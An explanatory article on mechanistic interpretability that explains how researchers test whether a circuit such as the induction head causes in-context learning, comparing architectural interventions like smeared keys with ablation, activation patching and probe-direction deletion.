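# Changing a Model's Architecture to Test Whether a Mechanism Causes a Capability

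## What does it mean to say that a circuit causes a capability?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine a neural network's weights and internal activity to work out how it computes its outputs. They often conclude that a particular circuit produces a particular ability. A circuit is a set of model components and connections that carry out one identifiable computation, and that computation is the mechanism. A capability is an ability that researchers measure by the model's behaviour on a defined set of tasks, however the model achieves it.

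Researchers can test such a claim by changing the network's design, or some other part of its training, so that the circuit becomes easier, harder or impossible to form. They then train the model and check whether the capability changes as the claim predicts. "Causes" can mean several things, and what the result proves depends on which meaning the claim uses. The best-studied case is the induction head, a component of language models that continues patterns from earlier in a text.

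### Inside a transformer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. Most current models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the vector at each position, as the layers update it, the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in. Layers are connected only through the stream, so a later layer can use an earlier layer's result only if that result is still there. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities.

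A standard layer has two parts. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately, and a set of attention heads moves information between positions. At position $t$, a head multiplies the residual-stream vector by three learned matrices to obtain a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. It compares the query with the key at every position $s$ up to and including $t$:

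$$A_{t,s} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head takes the weighted average of the values, multiplies it by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream at position $t$. The queries and keys therefore determine where information comes from, and the values and output matrix determine what information is moved.

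A linear model doesn't keep a separate key and value for each past token. Mamba, for example, updates a fixed-size hidden state as each token arrives (*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, 2026). *Transformers are SSMs* (2024) links the trouble such models have had with look-up tasks to the limited capacity of that state.

### The induction circuit

In the sequence A B C A, where each letter stands for a token, the next token is B if the text is repeating itself. Elhage and colleagues used the weights of a small two-layer transformer with no MLPs to work out how it predicts B.

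The first layer contains a previous-token head, which attends mainly to the position just before the current one. It copies the identity of that earlier token into the current position's residual stream, which then holds information about the two tokens in separate parts of the vector.

| Position | Token | Added by the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing (no earlier token) |
| 2 | B | "preceded by A" |
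| 3 | C | "preceded by B" |
| 4 | A | "preceded by C" |

The second layer contains the induction head. At position 4, it forms its query from the current token, A. It forms its keys from the previous-token head's output, so the key at position 2 encodes A, even though the token there is B. This key matches the query, so the head attends to position 2. The value at position 2 comes from the token there, B, so the head's output raises the logit of B.

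The circuit works whatever tokens A and B are, even random ones, so researchers can find it by feeding a model a random sequence followed by a copy of itself. Each head's prefix-matching score measures how strongly the head attends, while processing the copy, to the token that followed the current token in the original sequence. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by this attention pattern and the copying that follows from it.

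The standard circuit needs more than one attention layer. In a single layer, the attention score between position 4 (the second A) and position 2 (B) can depend only on what those positions hold at the start. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues observe in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) that these two positions start with no information in common. The one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues examined copied more crudely, by raising the probability of tokens that had occurred earlier, regardless of what had come before them.

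Two layers are also enough for a different circuit that does the same job. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of this "pointer-arithmetic" version in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. An earlier head attends to the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there. The output is the same as before, but the earlier head passes on a position instead of a token.

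### In-context learning and its score

In-context learning is improvement in a model's predictions from information in its input, without any change to its weights. Researchers measure it in two ways. The more familiar is few-shot accuracy: a prompt shows a few solved examples of a task, such as countries paired with their capitals, and the researchers count how often the model completes the next one correctly. Olsson and colleagues used a broader measure, the in-context learning score:

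$$\text{score} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

$L_n$ is the model's average loss at the $n$th token of its input, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A positive score means the model predicts better when it has more preceding text. The two positions are somewhat arbitrary, though Olsson and colleagues found that other choices did not change their conclusions. The sign also varies in the literature. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) subtract in the opposite order in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, so lower is better.

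In the models that Olsson and colleagues trained, the score stayed below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural) until about 2.5 billion tokens into training. It reached roughly 0.4 nats by about 5 billion tokens and stayed there. At 0.4 nats, the typical probability of the correct token is about one and a half times as high at token 500 as at token 50. Induction heads formed as the score rose. One-layer models never formed induction heads or gained much in-context learning. Based on this and other evidence, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large transformers.

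That proposal concerns the score, which does not track few-shot accuracy closely. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) used ablation to compare induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples demonstrate. Ablation removes a component of a trained model, or replaces its output with an uninformative value, while the model runs. In 12 models, few-shot accuracy depended mainly on the function-vector heads. The score depended more on induction heads in all but the smallest models, though the difference shrank as models got larger. Whether it is true that "induction heads cause in-context learning" therefore depends on which measurement the writer means.

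### Four claims inside one verb

Even with the capability fixed, "the circuit causes it" can mean any of four things:

1. The trained model uses the mechanism. Remove the circuit from the finished model and the capability suffers.
2. The mechanism had to form for the capability to be learned. Had training run without it, the capability would not have appeared.
3. Any model of this kind needs the mechanism. The architecture offers no other route to the capability.
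4. Having the mechanism is enough. A model that forms it thereby gains the capability.

If every model of a certain kind needs a mechanism for a capability, then each model of that kind with the capability uses the mechanism and had to form it. The reverse inferences are much weaker. A model may rely heavily on one circuit even though it could have learned another instead. It may also need a circuit early in training but later stop using it.

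There is strong evidence that trained models use induction heads for exact copying. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set the output of every induction head to zero while models predicted artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and one with 3 billion did much worse. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen other heads made little difference. But models don't necessarily rely on the same heads for related capabilities. When Feucht, Todd and colleagues ablated the heads that copy single tokens in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated word for word. Few-shot tasks depend even less on induction heads. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads but spared the strongest function-vector heads, models above a billion parameters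 lost about as much accuracy as they did from random ablation.

Few-shot learning may need induction heads to develop, even if the finished model hardly uses them for it. In the Pythia models, a public series with saved checkpoints, Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads emerge around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had earlier scored highly as induction heads, but no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that learning induction helps the model develop function-vector heads. Ablating a finished model cannot settle the matter because, as Barez and colleagues point out, it tests what the model needs at that checkpoint, not what caused the capability to develop.

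Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested the developmental claim directly in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained a billion-parameter model with no direct reward for the copying that induction heads do. By the end of training, its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% below that of an ordinary model. On 34 few-shot tasks that require producing an answer rather than copying it, the model averaged 22.1%, compared with the ordinary model's 15.1%, when the examples in the prompt never contained the answer. The usual burst of induction-head formation was evidently not necessary for these tasks. It is harder to say whether some weaker form of induction was necessary, because the method reduced prefix matching but did not eliminate it.

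Whether every model of a given kind needs a mechanism depends on how specifically the mechanism is described. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) compares architectures on associative recall, a task in which the model sees pairs of items and must return the partner of one of them. Transformers and Mamba both learned to solve it by induction, but Mamba has no attention heads and used its short convolutions, which are small filters that mix neighbouring tokens. Recall therefore doesn't require the circuit of two attention heads, and GPT-2's pointer arithmetic shows that this is also true within transformers. Recall may still require the more abstract mechanism of matching an earlier item and retrieving what went with it. People who disagree about whether a mechanism is necessary are sometimes only describing it at different levels.

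The weakest idea is that having the mechanism is enough. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to strengthen induction heads by inserting snippets into ordinary training text, each a run of 20 random tokens followed by the same run again. Induction-head activity rose reliably, but few-shot performance did not rise with it. At a billion parameters, the best average on standard benchmarks from any snippet mixture was 24.3, against 24.2 for natural text alone, and natural text did best on tasks that probe simple functions. Ablating the strongest induction heads also hurt the natural-text models most. Sabry and Belz conclude that eliciting a mechanism does not make it load-bearing, where "load-bearing" means that the trained model relies on the mechanism for the capability.

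"Sufficient" also has a narrower sense in the interpretability literature. Barez and colleagues call a circuit sufficient if it reproduces a behaviour when the experimenter overwrites all activity outside it with activity from an uninformative input. The circuit still works with the embeddings and output matrix that were trained alongside it, so passing this test in one model doesn't show that every model with such a circuit has the ability.

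### Ways to intervene in training

To test a claim about how a capability develops, researchers need a training-time intervention, a change made before or during training to promote or suppress a mechanism. An architectural intervention changes the model's structure before training, which affects what mechanisms the model can form or how easily it forms them. For example, a transformer cut to one layer cannot form the standard induction circuit. In their smeared-key experiment, Olsson and colleagues instead made induction easier to form by building the previous-token head's contribution into the keys.

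Researchers can also leave the model's structure alone and change the loss or the training data. Şahin and colleagues left out of the loss every token that the model could have predicted by copying what followed an earlier matching pair. Another way to change the loss is to add a regularizer, a term that penalises or favours some property of the network, such as a particular pattern of attention. Sabry and Belz changed only the data.

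The difference between changing the loss and changing the architecture matters most when a capability survives. With the loss changed, a transformer can still build the induction circuit, though it gains nothing directly from doing so. In the model that Şahin and colleagues trained, one head out of 128 still scored above 80% on prefix matching, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. They suggest that previous-token heads form because they are useful for other purposes, such as assembling words from their pieces, and that later heads then use them. An architecture that cannot form the circuit rules out such leftover heads, but it usually rules out other mechanisms too. A one-layer model lacks induction heads and everything else that needs two layers, so Olsson and colleagues call its poor in-context learning weak evidence that induction heads are the cause.

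These results are harder to compare because papers use "ablation" both for retraining a model with something changed and for disabling parts of a trained model. In engineering papers, an "ablation study" often means retraining the system without some part, or with a different setting, to see what difference it makes. Sabry and Belz use the word for the training runs they used to choose the length and frequency of their snippets, and also for zeroing heads in trained models. Muşat and colleagues reduced the training of a minimal two-layer transformer to 19 adjustable quantities, then trained it again with only the three that make up an induction head. They describe this as ablating the other 16, and found that the induction head emerged just as well and slightly sooner.

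A model retrained without a component has all of training to learn a substitute, whereas a finished model has no time to adapt when the component is removed. If the retrained model still has the capability, this shows that a model can learn the capability without the component, but the original model may still have depended on it completely.

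## What can ablation and activation patching show about a trained model?

Ablation and activation patching both leave a model's weights alone. The experimenter runs the finished model, overwrites the output of one or more components partway through, and measures how far the model's behaviour moves. Barez and colleagues define the effect of overwriting a set of components $S$ on an input $x$ as

$$s(S,x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big)$$

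Here $f$ is the model, $\tilde h_S$ is the replacement for the components' normal output, and $M$ is a measure of performance, such as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. A large positive effect means the model did much worse with the replacement.

### What goes in the component's place

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zero, mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a dataset, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on some other input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into an average part and a part that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the varying one. Suppose a head's output along some direction averages 10 and rises to 12 when the text repeats itself. On a repeating text, zero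 ablation removes 12 and mean ablation removes 2. If later layers depend on the constant 10, zero ablation does damage unrelated to repetition.

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a second prompt, which the experimenter chooses. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Only the landmark differs, so copying an activation from one run into the other tests whether that activation carries information about the landmark. The test will not detect components that represent only that the sentence is in English or that it concerns a location.

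Usually one prompt is clean, meaning that it produces the behaviour of interest, and the other is a corrupted version that does not. In noising, the experimenter copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to see what breaks. In denoising, the experimenter copies a clean activation into the corrupted run to see what recovers. The share of the behaviour that denoising restores is

$$r = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{corrupt}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

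If "Rome" leads "Paris" by 4 logits in the clean run, trails by 4 in the corrupted run and leads by 2 after patching, then $r = (2+4)/(4+4) = 0.75$.

Noising and denoising can identify different components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the pair. Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the completion. Denoising the neuron alone restores it, because the neuron's clean output already includes the head's effect, but denoising the head alone does not.

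Researchers can also easily overwrite the wrong activations. In GPT-2 small, each attention layer joins its heads' outputs and multiplies them by a single matrix before adding the result to the residual stream. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program that zeroed a head-sized slice after this multiplication, and so removed a little of every head's contribution. On a copying task, the program's scores were almost uncorrelated with those from a correct ablation ($r = 0.057$), and the two lists of the five most important heads, out of 144, had no head in common.

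### Which causal claims these methods can test

Ablation directly tests only one of the four possible meanings of "the circuit causes the capability", which is that the trained model uses the mechanism. When Olsson and colleagues ablated induction heads in small models, in-context learning fell, which is evidence that those particular models used the heads for in-context learning.

If a capability survives thorough removal of the mechanism, that is also evidence against the claim that every model of that kind needs the mechanism, because this model would be a counterexample. A drop in performance after removal cannot establish the claim, since it is measured on only one set of weights. Denoising can help test whether the mechanism is sufficient for the capability, but only within a network already trained to use it. Neither ablation nor activation patching tests whether the mechanism had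 to form during training.

Even the claim that a trained model uses a mechanism is harder to test than it looks.

### When two heads can do the same job

Suppose heads A and B each output 1 when they find an earlier match for the current token and 0 otherwise. A later MLP adds the two outputs, caps the sum at 1 and multiplies the result by 4 to give the logit of the correct token. The nine other possible tokens each have a logit of 0.

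| Heads removed | Sum of outputs | Logit of correct token | Probability of correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | 86% |
| A | 1 | 4 | 86% |
| B | 1 | 4 | 86% |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 10% |

Removing either head alone has zero effect, so an experimenter who removes one head at a time might conclude that the model uses neither. Removing both reduces the model to guessing. Denoising would find each head separately, because inserting A's clean output into a run where neither head finds a match raises the logit from 0 to 4. Removing heads in pairs would also work here, but GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and a real model may have more than two copies of a mechanism.

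The measure of performance can also hide an effect. If the MLP did not cap the sum, removing one head would lower the logit from 8 to 4 and the probability from 99.7% to 86%. The correct token would still rank first, so accuracy would not change. Huang's copying task was similar, since GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the answers right. On an arithmetic task it got none right, so accuracy could not fall. Huang therefore ranked heads by the log-probability of the correct answer, which can change in both cases.

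Real models often have redundant parts. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, describes a 2019 finding that 70–90% of the attention heads in BERT, an early Google language model, can be removed with little loss of performance.

### Self-repair, or the release of a counterweight

In the example above, both heads work all the time. Researchers have also reported heads that seem to start working only when another head fails. The best-known case involves sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". Name mover heads copy the right name to the output. When researchers ablate one of them, other heads, called backup name movers, contribute more. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which this self-repair replaced about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, ablation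 shows only about 30% of what the component contributes.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the components that appear to compensate for an ablation were already opposing the ablated component in the intact model. On this account, removing that component also removes their opposition, so nothing needs to switch on. Suppose one neuron adds 5 to the model's margin in favour of the right answer, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 2. Deleting the first neuron removes both contributions, so the margin falls by 3. A researcher who expected a fall of 5 would interpret the difference of 2 as repair, although no component had taken over the deleted neuron's role.

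A single deletion cannot distinguish these accounts, so Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the intervention. They asked four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that was otherwise identical. In each model they identified one or two "core" neurons that together accounted for 53–57% of the effect on the answer. They then set a core neuron's activation to a value $v$ and expressed that value as a dose:

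$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements, and $\Delta$ is its activation on the other statement minus its activation on the current one. A dose of 1 gives the neuron its normal activation, a dose of 0 gives it an activation that carries no information about which statement the model is reading, and a dose of −1 gives it the activation for the other statement.

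The formula shows how arbitrary zero ablation can be. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Setting it to 0 on the true statement gives a dose of −2, which is a stronger signal for "false" than the false statement produces. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but the dose can be far from 0 on individual examples. It fell outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of prompt pairs for one of GPT-2's two main name movers, and on 8% for the other.

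If a backup switched on when the core failed, its contribution should stay flat and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues instead found that contributions changed roughly in a straight line,

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda,$$

where $E_r$ is the contribution of a later component $r$ to the right answer, $\text{own}_r$ is the part that does not depend on the core, and $\gamma_r$ is a fixed slope. They tested 81 later components, mostly single neurons, and 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights, with negative slopes, and 16 reinforced the core. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at ½ and −½, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten later heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

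This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these cases, but the extra doses lay between the fitted ones, so they would not rule out a gentle curve. The main experiments also covered only one task, measured at a single token. A small drop after an ablation understates what the component does in normal operation if backups switch on. If counterweights were there all along, the drop is the component's true net effect, and its direct contribution to the output overstates that effect.

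### Information that survives the ablation

Researchers often ablate a direction in the residual stream instead of a whole component. They train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts some variable from the model's activations, and get a unit vector $\hat w$ from it. They then subtract the activation's component along that vector, $h' = h - (h\cdot\hat w)\hat w$, and run the rest of the model. If the model still does the task, they conclude that it did not need the variable.

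Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested whether this procedure removes the variable. The study used small transformers, Mamba models and older recurrent networks, trained on three tasks that require tracking a variable along a sequence. In the Dyck task, the model outputs how deeply nested the current position is in a string of brackets. In parity, it outputs whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. In $S_3$, it outputs the combined result of a series of reorderings of three objects. After deleting the probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on what was left. In 58 of 60 trained models, the new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy. For a transformer on Dyck, probe accuracy was 1.000 both before and after the deletion, and for Mamba on parity, it went from 0.987 to 0.988.

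A two-coordinate example shows why. Suppose a model stores a variable $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. The deletion leaves $(0, y)$, so a new probe can still read $y$ perfectly from the second copy. The model fails if its later layers use the first copy and succeeds if they use the second. Neither result tests whether the model needs $y$, because the second copy remains.

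Jiang then deleted directions one after another, training a new probe each time, until no linear probe did better than chance or he had deleted 100 of the 128 dimensions. For comparison, he also deleted equal numbers of random directions. The table gives the share of above-chance task accuracy that two of the architectures lost after 32 deletions.

| Task | Model | Directions found by probes | Random directions |
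|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck | Transformer | 0.829 | 0.038 |
| Dyck | Mamba-2 | 0.672 | 0.010 |
| Parity | Transformer | 0.516 | 0.000 |
| Parity | Mamba-2 | 0.975 | 0.000 |
| $S_3$ | Transformer | 0.491 | 0.004 |
| $S_3$ | Mamba-2 | 0.725 | 0.005 |

On parity and $S_3$, deleting a single direction had reduced performance by at most 4.9%, which would normally count as evidence that the models did not rely on it. Deleting the full set of directions reduced performance by between 78% and 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture. The exception was Mamba on parity, where the performance of one of the four trained models did not drop even though a new probe could no longer read the variable.

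The fuller deletion also has problems. On Dyck, removing 100 random directions reduced the transformer's accuracy by 59%, so a large drop after deleting that many directions is weak evidence that the model used the variable. In many of the models, a probe could still predict the variable better than chance after the maximum number of deletions. The variable may also remain in a form that no linear probe can read.

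### Circuits that are not specific to their task

Even if an ablation removes the right thing and the capability collapses, the model may need the removed components for almost everything. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* on five language models and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. They used two fast approximations to activation patching to score every attention head and MLP block on 1,000 examples of each task. The highest-scoring 10% of components formed an example's circuit, and components that appeared in at least half of these circuits formed the task's circuit.

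These circuits were consistent across examples. With the first scoring method, a median of 88.6% of an example's circuit belonged to the task's circuit. Ablating the circuits also usually hurt performance more than ablating the same number and type of random components. But ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than ablating a different task's circuit. With the second scoring method, the difference was 5.4 points.

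By contrast, circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their tasks but recurred less across examples. Ablating a task's own neurons reduced performance by 29.4 points more than ablating another task's with the first method and 26.8 points more with the second, but the median share of neurons that recurred across examples was only 3.9% and 4.5%, respectively. One explanation for the difference is that whole components perform many functions. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of these were MLP blocks. The circuits also depended heavily on the scoring method. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task had less in common than circuits that the first method found for different tasks.

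Huang's copying experiment has the same weakness. After correcting the program, Huang picked the five heads with the largest effects on half of the examples and tested them on the other half. Ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 nats on average, against 0.029 for randomly chosen heads. But the evidence that these heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic was weak ($p = 0.078$) and became weaker in a larger run ($p = 0.274$). The ablation found heads that GPT-2's copying depends on, but three of the five are in the first layer, where the standard induction head cannot form, so those three can't be the heads that do the matching.

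### Why a drop does not show what learning required

A model trained without a part can learn a substitute for it, which a finished model that loses the part cannot do. In the two-head example, a model trained with only head A would do the task well. It would fail if head A were then removed, even though another model could have learned the task using head B.

In *Beyond receptive fields*, Tian (2026) studied convolutional networks that label each position along a DNA sequence by ancestry. These networks combine information from neighbouring positions, and certain blocks of layers let them use positions farther away. Tian compared removing these blocks from trained networks with training new networks without them. The table shows the accuracy lost in each case, by how the network normalises its activations (rescales them to a standard range).

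| Values pooled for normalisation | Blocks removed after training | Trained without the blocks |
|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | 0.425 | 0.374 |
| Each position separately | 0.437 | 0.374 |
| The whole sequence | 0.417 | 0.042 |
| The whole sequence, across several channels | 0.410 | 0.045 |

Ablation reduces performance by nearly the same amount in every row, but the reduction after retraining without the long-range blocks differs by a factor of eight or more. When normalisation uses the whole sequence, it gives every position a summary of the distant context, and a network trained without those blocks learns to use that summary. Ablation doesn't reveal this alternative because it also removes the normalisation layers inside the blocks, and the remaining weights cannot adjust. On real human DNA, ablation lowered accuracy by 0.292, while retraining without the blocks lowered it by 0.018.

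Standard transformers normalise each position separately, so they lack this shortcut. The first two rows suggest that ablation and retraining can agree fairly well without the shortcut, but an experimenter who ran only the ablation would not know which row applied. Leavitt and Morcos objected to single-unit ablation on similar grounds and changed training instead.

The opposite mismatch can also occur. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) examines a model that had learned a behaviour from training examples that warned against it. Setting four features associated with the behaviour to zero while the model ran left the behaviour's rate at 88%. Fine-tuning the model with the identified features held at zero reduced the rate to 0%. Fine-tuning changed the weights, so the 0% and 88% figures describe different networks.

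### The case for working on the finished model

The clearest advantage of ablation and activation patching is that they take little computation. Huang's analysis of GPT-2 small, including all 144 heads and the comparisons with random heads, took 199 seconds on a 10-core Apple processor without a graphics card. Ordinary patching needs a separate run of the model for each component, but faster approximations avoid this. Barez and colleagues describe one that estimates the importance of every connection from two forward passes and one backward pass. A researcher can therefore screen thousands of candidates and reserve retraining for the few that matter.

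Researchers often have to intervene on a trained model because they cannot retrain it. Ahmad and colleagues worked on Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models, whose makers released the weights but not the full training data, so outsiders could not repeat the training even if they could pay for it. Retraining also gives only indirect answers to questions about one particular model, such as whether a deployed system relies on a certain circuit, because the retrained system is a different model.

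## What did changing the attention keys show about induction heads?

In 2022 Olsson and colleagues ran the first well-known architectural test of a mechanism in a language model. They tested whether induction heads cause the jump in in-context learning that occurs as the heads form, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. Ordinary one-layer models show neither the heads nor the jump, so they changed the attention keys to let a single layer perform induction, trained new models, and checked whether in-context learning appeared too.

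### The jump in training

Olsson and colleagues call this stretch of training the phase change. In large models it comes perhaps 1–2% of the way through training, yet over three quarters of the final in-context learning score develops during it. It also appears as a small bump in the training loss, the only point where the curve steepens instead of flattening. In small models, the loss first diverges from that of a one-layer model during this phase.

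The changes in individual predictions look like the effect of induction heads, which copy whatever followed the current token last time. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, a model that had been through the phase change was better at completing "The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times. It was worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

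The jump also occurred in small models trained only on books, and its timing did not match a scheduled change in the training settings. In the small models it came at around 1 to 3 billion tokens, which partly overlaps with the period when the learning rate was gradually increasing (the first 1.5 billion), but the one-layer models had the same schedule and showed no jump.

None of this shows that induction heads caused the improvement. Olsson and colleagues point out that at this stage the models might have been learning the more general skill of combining attention heads in different layers. That skill would make induction heads possible, along with other mechanisms that could raise the score. Ordinary one-layer models can't help distinguish these explanations, because they lack all of these mechanisms.

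### Why one layer is not enough

A one-layer model cannot form the standard induction circuit, because it has no earlier head to record at position B that A came before it. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved a related lower bound on model size. Their task is to output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. If a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, embedding dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of numerical precision solves this task on all inputs of length $n$, then $hmp$ must grow at least in proportion to $n$.

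The proof turns the transformer into a way of sending messages. Alice has $k$ bits, and Bob wants to know one of them. Alice doesn't know which, and only she can send a message, so she must send at least $k$ bits. Now suppose her bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second. They write the sequence

$$0\;\;1\;\;?\;\;0\;\;0\;\;1\;\;?$$

Alice's bits are in the second, fourth and sixth places. Bob puts a question mark right before the bit he wants and a zero right before each of the others. The final question mark matches Bob's, so the correct output is the token after Bob's, which is 0.

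In a one-layer model, each head's output at the last position is a weighted average over the sequence. Each token's contribution depends only on that token, its position and the final question mark. For each head, Alice can therefore add up her own tokens' contributions and send Bob the result as $m$ numbers and a total weight. Bob adds his tokens' contributions and computes the answer. The message takes on the order of $hmp$ bits, so $hmp$ must be at least proportional to $k$, and hence to $n$. This argument fails with two layers, because the first layer can mix Bob's tokens into Alice's before the second layer processes them.

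A two-layer transformer can solve the same task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed dimension and a precision that grows only as $\log n$. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are also enough for a harder version, in which the model must match the last $k$ tokens instead of only the current one.

The theorem does not make one-layer induction impossible. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) notes that bounds of this type trade one resource against another, and do not show that a given number of heads fails at every dimension and precision. The small models that Olsson and colleagues trained had 12 heads per layer, 768 dimensions and a context of 8,192 tokens. Even before counting bits, $12 \times 768 = 9{,}216$ is larger than the context length, so the bound does not rule out induction in their one-layer models.

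In practice, though, extra width does not seem to help. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, trained models to recall the partners of several items from a list of pairs. Two-layer transformers solved the task, but one-layer transformers did no better than guessing, even when widened. The one-layer models failed to fit their training data, yet their loss still showed a drop like the one that accompanies induction heads. A sudden drop in loss is therefore poor evidence of induction unless researchers also examine the heads.

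### Putting the previous token into the key

Olsson and colleagues reasoned that induction does not need a second layer as such. It needs keys that depend on both the attended token and the token before it. In their "smeared key" architecture, each head blends the two keys directly:

$$\tilde{k}_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $k_j$ is the ordinary key at position $j$, and $\alpha$ is a number that each head learns during training. The function $\sigma$ converts $\alpha$ into a weight between 0 and 1. At a weight of 1, the head is an ordinary attention head. At 0, each position uses the key of the token before it. The first token has no predecessor, so it keeps its own key.

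Take the sequence X A B C A, where the model should predict B. Suppose that the query from the final A scores 10 against the key of any A and 0 against the key of any other token, after scaling. If $\sigma(\alpha) = 0.1$, the key at B is one tenth B and nine tenths A, so its score is 9. The key at the first A is one tenth A and nine tenths X, so its score is only 1. The softmax then gives these attention weights:

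| Position | Token | Ordinary key, $\sigma(\alpha)=1$ | Equal blend, $\sigma(\alpha)=0.5$ | Mostly previous token, $\sigma(\alpha)=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 2 | A | 50.0% | 33.2% | 0.0% |
| 3 | B | 0.0% | 33.2% | 99.9% |
| 4 | C | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 5 | A | 50.0% | 33.2% | 0.0% |

With ordinary keys, the head attends to the A's and cannot move on to B, but with a mostly smeared key, it attends directly to B. The values are not smeared, so the head copies B itself from that position.

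Olsson and colleagues reasoned that if induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and deeper models might go through it sooner. If induction heads are only one of several major contributors, some of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time.

Olsson and colleagues trained each smeared-key model alongside a control that differed only in having ordinary keys. The one-layer smeared-key model went through the phase change and its control did not. The two-layer smeared-key model went through it earlier than its control. They describe the second result as applying to "two-layer and larger models", but present smeared-key models with only one and two layers. They also trained each model only once. Chance variation between runs could more easily explain a difference in timing than a phase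 change that occurs in only one of the two models.

The one-layer result is also evidence against the idea that the jump comes from learning to combine attention layers. A one-layer model has no layers to combine, but the jump still occurred once the keys included the previous token.

### Why ablation got the higher grade

Olsson and colleagues graded each line of evidence, both for the claim that induction heads contribute some in-context learning and for the claim that they contribute most of it.

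| Claim | Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some | Smeared keys | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Some | Ablation | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | No grade |
| Most | Smeared keys | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Most | Ablation | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | No grade |

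"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" describes ablation as by far its strongest evidence where it was available. The researchers ran each model once and recorded its attention patterns, then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and the patterns held fixed. In small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all of the in-context learning score from the start of the phase change until the end of training.

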